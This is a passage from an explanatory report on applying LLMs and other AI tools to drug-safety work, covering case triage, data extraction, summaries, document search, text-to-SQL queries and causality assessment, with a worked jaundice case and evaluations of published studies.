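That pattern may well have been true on average in the training data, which would have helped the system score well in tests. But seriousness depends on what happened to the patient, and a hospital stay counts as serious whether the drug is an antibiotic or a common painkiller. CIOMS suggests choosing another model, looking for gaps in the training data or preventing the system from using the drug's name. A company could also test for the fault by changing only the drug's name in a set of reports. If the nurse's case changes from serious to non-serious when "drug X" becomes "ibuprofen", the system is relying on the drug's name.

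The Swedish Medical Products Agency has explored a safer use of such predictions. In *BERT based natural language processing for triage of adverse drug reaction reports* (2023), Bergman, Dürlich and colleagues predicted seriousness from a report's free text and adverse event terms, to find reports that had been mislabeled at submission. If staff use the prediction only to move reports up the queue, a mistaken "non-serious" does no harm, because the report keeps the place it would have had anyway. Using it to move reports down as well would be much riskier.

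### Evidence from live use

Few of the 83 studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed used LLMs in live work. Two team members independently judged the studies' evaluation designs, and one found a high risk of bias in 58 studies while the other found it in 63. About half of the studies had a high risk of not applying to other settings.

One of the exceptions comes from the French pharmacovigilance team of the drug company Bayer. *Assessment of the Efficiency of a ChatGPT-Based Tool, MyGenAssist* covers 122 cases over four months, in which staff used the tool to help write the letters that document cases. They worked faster with it, and Bayer planned to extend its use to local teams worldwide. The team acknowledges that 122 cases is a small number for analysing how often people replied. The reply rate matters more than the time saved, because an unanswered letter leaves missing details, such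 as a drug's start date, blank.

Letters are a low-risk first use for an LLM. Extraction errors are harder to notice and last longer, so Bayer's experience with letters provides little evidence about whether an LLM can fill in case records without review.

### Which fields a person should check

The 69 fields differ in how much harm an error does and in whether software could catch it, so checking them all with equal care would be a poor use of a reviewer's time. An error in the patient's sex is usually easy to detect by comparing it with the source, and it seldom changes what happens to the case. A missing medicine can change the whole meaning of the report, and it is hard to detect because software has no wrong value to compare with the source.

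| Field or decision | Error to look for | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| No valid case | A report that nobody will open again | Targeted searches and samples of discarded texts |
| Number of patients | Missing cases from an article | A person reads every article with several patients |
| Non-serious | An overlooked hospital stay or other criterion | A person reads the whole source |
| Medicines and their roles | A missing or wrongly blamed drug | A person reads the whole source |
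| Treatment and event dates | A made-up date, or a date given to the wrong drug | Software looks for the date in the source; a person checks what it refers to |
| Age, sex, lot number | A copying error | Software compares with the source; people check samples |

Even when the model has found the name of every medicine, a person needs to record whether each one is a suspect or was merely taken at the same time, and sometimes which suspect is the main one. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*, treat this last choice as causal attribution, which is difficult with spontaneous reports. In the jaundice case, an LLM that listed drug X as the suspect and the antibiotic as background treatment would have made a medical judgement in what looks like a data entry field. Intake staff should record both as suspects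 and leave the medical reviewer to assess the role of each.

Dates fall in between because a program can only partly check them. If the record says that drug X started on 12 May, a program can check whether that date appears in the email, which would catch most invented dates. It can't easily tell whether 12 May was the start of drug X or of the antibiotic. A person can check this in a few seconds, and the interval between the first dose and the jaundice is calculated from the start date.

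Some fields shouldn't go through an LLM. The reporting deadline runs from the date the company received the email, and the mail server already records that date exactly.

For a short email, these checks amount to reading the whole text, so the model mainly saves typing. It would save more time on long documents, such as a 60-page hospital record, where reading takes most of the time. Before staff stopped reading those in full, a company would need good evidence of how often the model omits information. It could have staff extract the data from the source without seeing the model's output and then compare the two. If the model found the reason for seriousness in all of 300 randomly chosen serious cases, the company could be fairly confident that the model misses the reason in fewer than 1% of such cases. The company would need to repeat the test for scanned documents, for each major language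 and after every change of model.

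## Summaries, narratives and document search

Besides filling in fields, staff write a narrative for each case, summarise long hospital records for the medical reviewer, and search the company's files for similar cases. LLMs can do all of this fluently, but prose is harder to check than fields because a paragraph that leaves out a drug can look complete, with no empty field to show that something is missing.

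### Inventions, omissions and overstated causes

An LLM writing about a case can invent a fact, omit one, or overstate what the evidence shows about the cause. It could make all three errors when working from the nurse's email.

| Error | Example | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "She started drug X on 12 May" | Search the email for the date |
| Omitted fact | No mention of the antibiotic | Read the whole email and ask what is missing |
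| Overstated cause | "Drug X caused jaundice" | Compare the wording with the nurse's |

In the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, AI output included invented drug names, made-up mechanisms for drug interactions and unsupported claims about cause. Wu and colleagues warn that a summary can read well while omitting clinical details or overstating causation.

Suppose an LLM summarises the jaundice case like this:

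> A 67-year-old woman developed jaundice ten days after starting drug X. She spent two nights in hospital. She stopped taking drug X and recovered.

The summary omits amoxicillin-clavulanate, so the medical reviewer would see one suspect drug and a recovery after the patient stopped it. This makes the case against drug X look stronger than it is, even though the summary includes no claim that the drug caused anything. A reviewer who checked the summary against the email sentence by sentence would find every sentence true.

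A wrong date is easier to notice than the missing antibiotic. The reviewer can search the email for "12 May", and the date might conflict with another one in the record. The omission creates no such conflict, and she has no term to search for. If a summary of a 60-page hospital record contains 15 statements, she can check them all with 15 searches and still not discover an omission.

In the terms used for search tools, invented facts lower a summary's precision and omissions lower its recall. The jaundice summary has perfect precision and, if every fact counts equally, fairly high recall, but the one missing fact could change the medical assessment.

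Published tests don't always separate these errors. Venugopal's *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 used review documents from drug applications to summarise how food affects a drug. FDA professionals judged 85% of the summaries factually consistent with a reference summary, but a consistent summary can still be incomplete. Kim and colleagues describe a test by Ying and colleagues in which ChatGPT's summaries of drug labelling were readable and informative, but needed careful quality control so that they did not omit safety-critical content.

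Both tests used models that are now old, and people leave things out of summaries too. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which LLM summaries of long clinical texts did well in both clinicians' ratings and automatic scoring. A fair test would give the same records to the model and experienced staff, then count the important facts each left out.

The FDA, too, listed summarising adverse events among the uses of Elsa, the LLM assistant it introduced for its own staff in June 2025. A count of the drugs, diagnoses and test results missing from such summaries would be more informative than an overall accuracy score.

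### What guardrails can catch

Guardrails restrict what an LLM can produce or check its output before anyone uses it. Kim and colleagues describe a position paper in which Hakim and colleagues argue that unrestricted LLM output poses unacceptable risks in drug safety, and that responsible use requires structured control of the output, grounding in facts and a human in the loop. Wu and colleagues list similar safeguards and add that the system should take the model's uncertainty into account when it sends work to reviewers.

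For a narrative of the jaundice case, a set of guardrails might work as follows:

1. A program searches the email for every name in a drug dictionary and finds drug X and amoxicillin-clavulanate.
2. The LLM receives a template that asks for the patient, medicines, timing, event and outcome. It has to write "not stated" where the email gives no answer.
3. The program searches the finished draft for drug names and compares them with its first list. If a name is missing or new, the draft goes to a person.
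4. It checks that each date and number in the draft also appears in the email.
5. It highlights causal wording, such as "due to" or "drug-induced", that the nurse did not use.

The third step would catch the missing antibiotic if the nurse had named it. If she had written "some tablets for her chest", the dictionary search would find nothing. The check would also raise false alarms. If the nurse had written in the email that the woman never took paracetamol, the program might flag the narrative for leaving the drug out.

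Longer documents are harder to summarise. A hospital record may list 30 medicines, too many to name in a summary. A company rule requiring only the medicines the patient was taking when the event began could leave out amoxicillin-clavulanate, which can cause jaundice after the course has ended. Deciding which medicines a summary may omit is a medical judgement, even if a programmer writes the rule.

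Like the date check on case fields, the check on numbers can't verify what a value refers to. The check on causal wording would miss "She stopped taking drug X and recovered" because the sentence has no causal word. Software also shouldn't simply delete causal language. If the nurse had written that drug X caused the jaundice, the company would have to preserve her opinion.

Guardrails work best where a program can compare lists of names or numbers. They are much weaker at judging whether a fact matters or what a sentence implies. A company can measure how well a guardrail works by taking 200 correct narratives, deleting one medicine from each and counting how many deletions the guardrail detects. The company should also run the unaltered narratives through the guardrail to count false alarms.

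### When several models work in sequence

Wu and colleagues expect combined systems in which one model might summarise each document in a case file, a second combine the summaries and a third write the narrative. Dividing the work makes each step easier to test, but it also adds points where a fact could be lost.

Suppose each of the three models preserves 95% of the important facts it receives. If the losses are independent, about 86% reach the narrative.

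0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

The later models cannot restore a fact that the first one dropped. If the first model omits the antibiotic, the narrative can be misleading even if the second and third make no further errors. Causal wording can also become stronger from one model to the next. A hospital doctor's "possible drug reaction" might become "drug reaction" in the first summary and "reaction to drug X" in the narrative.

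For the same reason, a model that checks the final text needs the original documents. If it compares the narrative only with the intermediate summaries, it will find no discrepancy and approve the omission. Logging the intermediate summaries lets staff see which step dropped the antibiotic and correct that step instead of rewriting the instructions for the whole system.

### Searching a company's safety documents

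A reviewer of the jaundice case might ask whether anyone has reported liver problems with drug X before, and the answer could be in the company's old safety reviews or letters to regulators. The CIOMS report includes a use case in which a generative AI system searches a large collection of unstructured safety documents and summarises what it finds. CIOMS cautions that its use cases predate its guidance, so their developers may not have considered every principle in it.

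The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. The system finds passages that seem relevant to the question and gives them to an LLM to use in its answer. Without these passages, the LLM would have to rely on its training data, which would not normally include the company's internal files.

Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2025), in *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation*, describe such a system in detail. They built it to write database queries at GSK, but a document search can follow the same steps:

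1. The system splits the documents into pieces of 1,000 characters. Each piece overlaps the next by 200 characters, which makes it less likely that a sentence is cut in two.
2. A separate model converts each piece into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pieces with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system converts the user's question in the same way and finds the seven pieces closest to it.
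4. GPT-4 receives the question and those seven pieces and writes the answer.

A user can check the answer against the retrieved passages, which is a considerable advantage over an answer based only on the model's training. But the LLM can't use a passage that the search did not find. If one passage introduces drug X and the next describes how "the patient" turned yellow, a search for drug X and jaundice may miss the second passage. If twelve old reviews mention jaundice, a search that returns seven passages cannot cover them all. This kind of search is therefore a poor way to count cases, however good the LLM is.

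A test of newer models shows how much their answers depend on retrieval. In *Confident but unsupported* (June 2026), Shi, Ma and colleagues asked five LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to rate the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs. The models answered either from memory or from a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a medical literature database, with three repeats in each condition. In the second condition, the team instructed the models to withhold judgement if the packet contained no direct evidence.

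The packet had no direct evidence on 38 of the drugs. When the models answered from memory, they withheld judgement on only 5% to 33% of these drugs, depending on the model. With the packet and its rule, they withheld it every time. The prompt flagged when a drug had no direct records, so the result shows that the models can follow an explicit rule, not that they can recognise weak evidence unaided.

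The rule also nearly eliminated confident low-risk answers about drugs that reference databases link to liver injury, though not all of those answers were wrong. Two experts examined 24 low-risk answers given from memory. One found all the risk ratings reasonable. The other accepted 22 of the ratings but considered three answers too reassuring. One of the three was about aliskiren, a blood pressure drug. The second expert thought the model's low-risk rating was defensible, but not its score of zero or its confident wording about liver safety. Reassurance can therefore go beyond the evidence, just as a claim of causation can.

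When Shi and colleagues searched PubMed again, they found direct evidence in titles or abstracts for five drugs beyond the nine covered by the original packet. For those five, the models followed the rule correctly, but a user would have learned nothing about the published evidence. Full articles and product labels, which the second search did not cover, may contain more evidence.

If a company's tool finds nothing on drug X and the liver, its answer should be "no direct evidence in the retrieved passages", with a list of the documents it searched. "No evidence of liver injury" would be a much stronger claim. Because a well-written answer can hide a poor search, the company should also test retrieval separately from writing, using questions for which staff already know the relevant documents.

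Citations need checking too. In the evidence-based condition, the models cited only references from the packet, so none were invented. But a real reference may not support the sentence it accompanies, and a reviewer has to open it to find out.

### Turning questions into database queries

A database query is more suitable than a document search for counting cases or listing all of them. Most safety databases require queries in SQL, a formal language that many safety scientists cannot write, so they have to ask a technical colleague, which causes delays. Painter and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to translate scientists' questions into SQL. CIOMS includes the same kind of tool among its use cases.

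GSK's database is a demanding test because it contains more than 5 million cases in over 500 tables, the largest of which has nearly 1.3 billion rows. The team took 60 questions from old user logs and compared GPT-4's queries with an expert's. They ran three rounds and gave GPT-4 a different reference document in each.

| Reference document | Passed | Needed up to two edits | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
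| Full schema | 5 (8.3%) | 8 | 47 |
| Schema for 33 essential tables | 6 (10%) | 24 | 30 |
| Business context document | 47 (78.3%) | 8 | 5 |

The schema lists the tables and columns in the database. The business context document described 33 important tables in plain language and added a glossary, the relationships between tables and the company's own rules. Reducing the schema to 33 tables produced more queries that were nearly right, but hardly any more that passed. Most of the improvement came from the explanations in the context document.

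The context document defines a new case as one that is unassigned, or that has been assigned to someone who has not yet accepted it. If 12 cases were unassigned and five were awaiting acceptance, the correct answer to "How many new cases are there?" would be 17. A query for unassigned cases alone would return 12, and a query based on recent arrival dates might return a different number. Even a better model could not reliably work out the company's definition from column names.

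The other example is a question about follow-up letters to patients. The database stores letters as attachments to cases rather than in their own table, and the context document includes a rule for the model to look for a classification containing "FU Attempt". Without that rule, GPT-4 did not find the connection. The classification does not mention a recipient, so if staff file letters to nurses in the same way, a query based on it alone would count those too.

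The full schema scored low partly because of the system's design. The schema was 290 pages long. If each page had 2,000 characters, the system would have split it into about 725 pieces and given GPT-4 seven of them, or 1%. Newer models can process far more text at once, so they might do much better with the schema alone, though they would still need the business rules.

The 78.3% may also overstate how well GPT-4 would do in everyday use. The team chose the 33 tables for the reduced schema by looking at the expert's queries for the same 60 questions, and the context document also covered 33 tables, apparently the same ones. A new question about any other table would have less support. With the context document, GPT-4 also did worse on complex questions, passing on 41 of the 48 simpler ones but only six of the 12 most complex.

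### Queries that run but select the wrong cases

A database query with a syntax error returns an error message, so the user knows that something went wrong. If a query runs but selects the wrong cases, the table it returns may look normal. For example, a scientist who asks for all liver events on drug X, together with the patients' liver test results, might not notice that the table contains the wrong cases.

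| Fault in the query | Effect |
|---|---|
| Keeps only cases that have test results | Leaves out the nurse's case, because her email gave none |
| Counts rows for events instead of cases | Counts a patient with jaundice, hepatitis and raised enzymes three times |
| Keeps only cases with drug X as the main suspect | Leaves out cases that list another suspect first |

The first fault is particularly easy to overlook. SQL's default join drops every record without a match in both tables, so the query would leave out the least documented cases without warning. Losing one case could hide a signal, as could wrongly merging two reports.

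The pass rates do not show how often this kind of error would mislead someone. Painter and colleagues counted as failures queries that could not run, queries that returned the wrong data, and cases where GPT-4 returned a message that it could not write a query. The last of these is harmless by comparison. The queries that needed small edits are also ambiguous, since some may only have returned an extra column while others needed their table joins corrected. An expert could fix them quickly, but the tool is intended for people who can't read SQL.

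These users need a way to check the selected cases rather than the code. They could start with a few known cases, checking that the results include the nurse's case and exclude a case of headache on drug X. The system could also show how many cases each condition removes. If requiring a test result reduces the list from 40 cases to 22, the scientist can see the problem without knowing how SQL joins tables.

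It helps to restate the query in plain language, but the restatement has to come from the query itself. An LLM that also sees the original question may describe what the scientist wanted instead of what the query does. For results that go to a regulator or influence a safety decision, someone who knows both SQL and the database should review the query. The company can then save and reuse the approved query instead of checking a newly generated one every month. It should repeat the tests when the database changes, because the context document may then be out of date.

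### Drafting periodic safety reports

Writing the periodic safety reports that companies send to regulators involves both queries and summaries. These reports compile what the company has learned about a drug over a set interval, and they take a lot of time to write. Venugopal argues that LLMs could generate them from templates and make them more consistent. This is a claim about what LLMs could do, and summarising food effects is a much narrower task than writing a full safety report.

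A cautious design would take every number from an approved query and use the LLM only for the text around it. A program could then check that the numbers in the text match those in the tables. This would catch a draft that reported eight cases of jaundice as eighteen, but not a query that had selected the wrong eight cases, so someone has to review the selection before the LLM starts writing.

People also have to check comparisons. Suppose the company received five reports of jaundice when 10,000 patients were taking drug X, and eight in the next period, when 20,000 were. A draft that said "reports of jaundice increased" would be correct, but the number per 10,000 patients fell from five to four. Giving only one of these facts may alarm readers unnecessarily or reassure them too much.

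If the LLM receives the previous report as a model for style, it may also carry over outdated conclusions, such as "no new information on liver safety" after the nurse's case has arrived. Reviewers should therefore check conclusions against the new data even where the wording has not changed.

### What the reviewer has to compare

The right comparison depends on what the LLM produced. In each case the reviewer needs something other than the generated text to work from.

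| Generated text | Compare it with | Look especially for |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative or case summary | The original report and all attachments | Missing medicines, illnesses or test results; changed order of events; stronger causal wording |
| Answer from a document search | The cited passages and the list of documents searched | Relevant documents that the search missed; claims that the passages do not support |
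| Database query | The company's definitions and some known cases | Missing cases, double counting and unintended conditions |
| Periodic safety report | Approved tables, individual case reviews and the previous report | Wrong selections, misleading trends and outdated conclusions |

Before opening a draft narrative, the reviewer could read the source and note the medicines, the other possible causes and the main dates. In the jaundice case, her notes would include two medicines, so she would immediately notice if the draft mentioned only one. This takes about a minute for the nurse's email, but for a 60-page hospital record it may use up much of the time the LLM saved.

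## Medical assessment of a single case

Once the narrative is accurate, a clinically qualified reviewer must judge how likely it is that drug X caused the jaundice. The nurse's case will reach the regulator whatever the reviewer concludes, but the reviewer's conclusion affects how seriously colleagues take the case later. Recent LLMs often agree with experts, but much less often in doubtful cases, where experts also disagree with one another.

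### What the reviewer weighs

The reviewer usually starts with timing. The patient must have taken the drug before the event, and the interval must fit how the drug could cause harm. An allergic rash can appear within hours, while liver injury often takes days or weeks, so ten days is plausible for many drugs. Whether it is plausible for drug X depends on earlier cases, and a new drug may not have any.

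The reviewer then considers what happened after the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge). Recovery supports a causal link, though many illnesses pass on their own, and here it can't distinguish between the two medicines. A reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again (a positive rechallenge) is some of the strongest evidence a single case can offer, but it is rare. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of one in 6,228 of the 1,484,350 cases in FDA data for 2024, or 0.4%. The woman's doctors would normally avoid restarting either drug, because a second liver injury can be worse than the first.

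Ruling out other causes is often the hardest part of the assessment. A scan and blood tests would largely rule out gallstones and viral hepatitis, but the email mentions neither test. The hospital may have done them and found nothing, which would make the drugs a more likely cause, or it may never have done them. Detailed liver results would also help in assessing the antibiotic, because liver injury from amoxicillin-clavulanate often impairs bile flow and leaves a recognisable pattern in the blood.

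The reviewer also draws on pharmacology, asking whether drug X or a related drug has harmed the liver before and whether there is a known mechanism. This evidence tends to make reviewers more suspicious of old drugs than new ones, which is a drawback in a system meant partly to find unknown reactions.

### Introspection, categories and scores

Many experts combine these considerations by global introspection, which means judging all the facts together without a formula. The method can take account of anything in the report, including details that a form has no field for. However, two experts can weigh the same fact differently, with no calculation to settle the disagreement.

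The WHO-UMC system, named after the WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, gives experts a common set of categories.

| Category | What it requires, in brief | Does drug X fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing and response to stopping, a specific recognised reaction, no other explanation, and rechallenge if necessary | No, because the antibiotic could explain the jaundice |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and response to stopping; other causes unlikely | Only if the reviewer can largely rule out the antibiotic |
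| Possible | Reasonable timing, but another drug or illness could explain the event | Yes |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and other plausible explanations | If she thinks ten days is wrong for drug X |
| Conditional | More data needed for a proper assessment | Yes, while the company waits for the nurse's reply |
| Unassessable | Information too scarce or contradictory, and no way to add to it | Perhaps, if the nurse never replies |

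"Possible" is the natural choice, but a reviewer could defend several of the others. The definitions depend on words such as "reasonable" and "unlikely", which she has to interpret for this drug and this patient.

The Naranjo score replaces some of that discretion with fixed scoring. It has ten questions, and an unknown answer scores zero. The drug's role is rated definite at a total of 9 or more, probable at 5 to 8, possible at 1 to 4, and doubtful at 0 or less.

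| Question | Yes | No | Drug X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return on a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
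| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **2** |

With a score of 2, drug X is a possible cause. Most of the zeros reflect missing information, so the result depends heavily on the question about other causes. If the nurse replies that the woman took her first antibiotic tablet on the day her skin turned yellow, and that tests excluded hepatitis and gallstones, the answer to that question changes from yes to no. The score then rises from 2 to 5, and drug X becomes a probable cause.

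The reviewer still has to decide when another cause is credible enough to count. If she answers yes, the score drops by one point whether she considers that cause 20% or 90% likely. She might also give a point for objective evidence because the nurse saw the jaundice, while a colleague might insist on a blood test.

The same reviewer could give amoxicillin-clavulanate a score of 3, with the extra point for earlier reports of jaundice. Both drugs are then possible causes. But if she doubts that drug X can harm the liver, she might decide that there is no credible alternative to the antibiotic, which would raise its score to 6 and make it a probable cause. The score makes it easier to find where two reviewers disagree, but not to determine which of them is right.

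### A network trained on past opinions

Cherkas and colleagues published a model in 2022 that predicts experts' causality assessments, and the CIOMS report includes it as a use case. It is a Bayesian network, a model that links factors by probabilities. Its inputs include the timing of the event, any rechallenge, whether the label lists the event, the patient's medical history and the reporter's opinion about the cause.

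The developers worked with experienced drug safety physicians on a decision tree called CASCADE. The tree produces a readable rationale, for instance that the label lists the event and the timing is plausible. The developers then used the tree to decide which factors in the network should be connected. They trained the network on 50,000 cases and tested it on another 20,000, all of which medical experts at a drug company had already assessed. The network did better than a version that learned its connections from the data, which suggests that the physicians' knowledge was useful even with so many examples.

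Its sensitivity (another name for recall) was 0.900, and its positive predictive value (precision) was 0.778. For every 1,000 drug-event pairs that were related according to the experts, this gives:

Found = 1,000 × 0.900 = 900

Missed = 1,000 − 900 = 100

Flagged in total = 900 ÷ 0.778 ≈ 1,157

False alarms ≈ 1,157 − 900 = 257

The 257 false alarms are hard to judge because CIOMS gives neither the number of unrelated pairs nor the specificity. If half of all pairs were related, there were 1,000 unrelated pairs and the network correctly cleared about 74% of them. If three quarters were related, there were only 333 unrelated pairs and it cleared about 23%. In that second case, a program that called every pair related would have had a precision of 75%, almost as high as the network's, and would have missed no related pairs.

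The test also measures agreement with the experts' past opinions, not whether those opinions were correct. The experts had used global introspection, so a network that reproduced their habits, including any bad ones, would score well. The reporter's opinion was also an input, so if the experts usually agreed with the reporter, the network could score well mostly by copying the reporter. The company could check this by looking only at cases where the expert and the reporter disagreed.

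The developers limited the model to solicited reports, where, according to CIOMS, they considered automation less risky. That is debatable, because these are the reports for which a judgement about cause can decide whether the regulator receives them. If the network wrongly rates a pair as unrelated and the reporter did not suspect the drug either, the company may never submit the report. The 100 misses per 1,000 therefore matter more than the 257 false alarms, which mostly lead to unnecessary submissions.

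CIOMS suggests adding label information for every drug in the case and data on illnesses that could explain the event. Both would matter for the jaundice case, where much of the doubt comes from what the antibiotic's label lists. The project remained in development and had no quality management plan for routine use.

### Language models and the easy answers

An LLM can work from the report's text and doesn't need tens of thousands of assessed cases. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested two now-old models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 150 US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. The models had to follow the WHO's procedure for vaccines, a sequence of questions in which some answers end the assessment with a fixed conclusion.

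Across the questions, GPT-3.5 agreed with a human expert in a median of 71% of cases and Gemini in 53%, while two human experts agreed with each other in 94%. GPT-3.5 followed the whole procedure correctly in only 34% of cases and Gemini in 7%. The reports they handled correctly tended to be shorter. For GPT-3.5, the median symptom description was 225 characters long in those cases and 361 in the rest.

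Many of the errors were in logic rather than medicine. In 65 of the 150 cases, Gemini answered that the event had occurred within a plausible time, which should have ended the procedure with a finding of "consistent" with a causal link, but it gave a different conclusion. Overall, its conclusion contradicted its answers in 46.7% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-3.5. A few lines of ordinary code could prevent this kind of error by deriving the conclusion from the answers. The code would not correct wrong answers, such as Gemini's failure in 13.3% of cases to recognise that the vaccines could cause heart inflammation.

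Some of the same researchers then tried models trained on biomedical text. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) used 140 FDA drug reports and 10 vaccine reports. The models, which the team chose in January 2025, were small, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The best one matched the human assessors' Naranjo category in about 64% of cases.

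Heckmann and colleagues describe the 64% as nearly double the 34% in the earlier study, but the two numbers measure different things. The 34% is the share of cases in which GPT-3.5 followed every step of the procedure correctly, whereas the 64% is the share with the same final category, whether or not every step was correct. The comparison therefore does not show that biomedical training helped.

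Even 64% agreement may not reflect much skill, because most of the reports fell into one category, "possible", and a program that always gave that answer might have done nearly as well. A model with only 1.1 billion parameters still matched the assessors in 57% of cases, although it often failed to follow its instructions. Agreement was highest on questions such as whether the event returned on a placebo, which can almost never be answered from a spontaneous report. It was much lower on timing, earlier evidence, objective confirmation and other causes, which determine the result in most cases.

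The team also reports 23% agreement for what it calls the WHO-UMC method and concludes that this method suits LLMs less well than the Naranjo score. However, the method it describes is the WHO's vaccine procedure, not the six categories above, and most of the reports were about drugs. The low agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well LLMs can use the WHO-UMC categories.

### Where a newer test found the difficulty

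Ha and colleagues did test those categories, with newer models that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5. They selected 55 FDA cases from 2024 and had three experts assess each suspect drug separately, for 337 assessments in all. They used the majority opinion as the reference answer. They tried six versions of the instructions and ran each model five times.

The best result came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the experts in 80.4% of assessments. GPT-5.4 reached 68.6% with its best instructions. Since the experts had rated 60.8% of the pairs "unlikely", a program that always gave that answer would have been right 60.8% of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the model and the experts use the categories about equally often, chance alone gives about 45% agreement here, so

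kappa = (0.804 − 0.45) ÷ (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.64

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.64 is a fairly good result. It is slightly inflated because the team chose the best instructions using the same cases it used to calculate the score. The 0.64 is also an average, and agreement differed widely between categories.

| Experts' category | Assessments | Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed |
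|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 | 92% |
| Probable | 87 | 79% |
| Possible | 39 | 28% |
| Unlikely | 205 | 91% |

The model did worst on "possible", the category that fits the jaundice case best. In an average run, it labelled about 35 pairs "possible", and the experts agreed on about 11 of them. It placed another 28 pairs that the experts considered possible in other categories, including about 16 under "unlikely". Ha and colleagues suggest using LLMs for a first sorting and sending the cases labelled "possible" to experts. Their own results count against this plan, because an expert who reviewed only those cases would not see the other 28.

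Confusing "possible" with "unlikely" would be especially harmful for solicited reports, because the distinction is close to the legal test of whether a causal link is a reasonable possibility. Running the model several times would not help much, because Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers agreed closely across runs (kappa 0.915), so it tended to repeat its mistakes.

The cases were also more complete than ordinary reports, because each had to include start and end dates for every drug. The nurse's email would not have qualified. The models received text assembled from coded fields, not the original narratives. None of the assessments were "conditional", so the test could not show whether a model would identify cases that needed more information.

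In a small FDA pilot, Wu and colleagues asked an LLM which reports in one well-documented case series contained enough information for a causality assessment. The model and the human reviewers largely agreed on the clear cases, but the model too often judged ambiguous ones sufficient. The finding is preliminary, and the team gives no error rates. Heckmann and colleagues' small models similarly tended to give confident answers where the human assessors wrote "unknown". In the jaundice case, such a model might confidently rate drug X as a probable cause when the right response is to ask the nurse for dates and test results.

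### The argument for expert judgement

The case for keeping causality assessment with experts combines four claims:

- Assessing one patient means weighing facts whose importance changes from case to case.
- Nobody has turned that weighing into rules that a computer could follow.
- Without such rules or agreed answers, nobody can show that a program does the job well enough.
- Qualified experts can do it, and can give reasons that other people can question.

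If all four are true, a company should let an expert decide and use AI at most to prepare the evidence.

The jaundice case supports the claim that a factor's importance changes with the event, since an overlapping antibiotic matters a great deal for jaundice and perhaps not at all for a broken wrist. Wu and colleagues add that new drugs can cause new syndromes, so success on familiar drug-event pairs does not guarantee success on new ones. People face this difficulty too, although an expert may be quicker to notice that a case is unlike any she has seen.

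Nobody has written the rules for judging causes, but this matters less than it did when automation meant programming each step. Doctors mostly learn to judge causes from examples and correction, and the Bayesian network learned partly the same way. A company can still measure a model's results if it has good answers to compare them with.

The claims about testing and about expert ability are harder to defend together, because experts supply the answers used in testing. The 61% rate of full agreement among human reviewers that Wu and colleagues cite comes from a 2017 paper by Han and colleagues on a tool for assessing FDA reports. How low 61% is depends on how many reviewers have to agree. If three reviewers each independently give the more common answer 85% of the time, all three will agree in about 62% of cases. Even so, the rate means that two experts would often give different answers.

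Experts agree more when they settle their conventions in advance. The three experts in the study by Ha and colleagues missed the team's target for agreement in a first trial. After discussing how to interpret the categories, they reached a kappa of 0.641 in a second trial and 0.762 in the main study. The best model's agreement with the experts' majority opinion was lower, at 0.64. The real gap is probably wider, because each expert's own vote helped to form the majority.

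Heckmann and colleagues report that their two assessors, a pharmacist and a senior doctor at the drug company Novo Nordisk, agreed on every question in all 150 reports. The researchers treat this agreement as a clear upper limit on the models' performance. Complete agreement on so many answers is surprising, and it would be useful to know how independently the two assessors worked. Even if they worked independently, they could both be wrong if they shared a convention.

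Disagreement among experts weakens the claim that they are reliable, but it does not show that AI is better. The studies score AI against the same disputed opinions, so a model that was right when the majority was wrong would score lower. For cases without a firm answer, the results measure only how closely a model's judgments match those of a particular group of experts.

The remaining difference between a doctor and an LLM is the ability to give reasons. This difference is smaller than it first appears, because a doctor's written explanation, like an LLM's, may omit what swayed her. She can still be asked what would change her mind, and she takes professional responsibility for her answer. Like the earlier argument from accountability, this supports having a person adopt the final conclusion, but it does not show that her conclusion is more often correct.

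Without AI, a report does not always get expert review. In *Automatic assessment of adverse drug reaction reports with interactive visual exploration*, a study with a monitoring centre in the Chinese province of Guangdong, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2022) say that experienced experts at such centres reviewed only a few of the reports. For the rest, a fallible AI opinion might be more useful than none, provided that nobody used it to close cases. But CIOMS warns on its *Working groups* page that automation aimed only at efficiency and financial targets could remove the value that people add. It describes pharmacovigilance as a system designed to capture data for judging causes in individual cases, so a company that stopped making those judgements would waste much of the data it collects.

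### Does skill at diagnosis carry over?

Another challenge to the argument comes from diagnosis, which also seems to need medical judgement. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which an AI system diagnosed more simulated cases correctly than generalist physicians did. Both the system and the physicians could ask questions and order tests.

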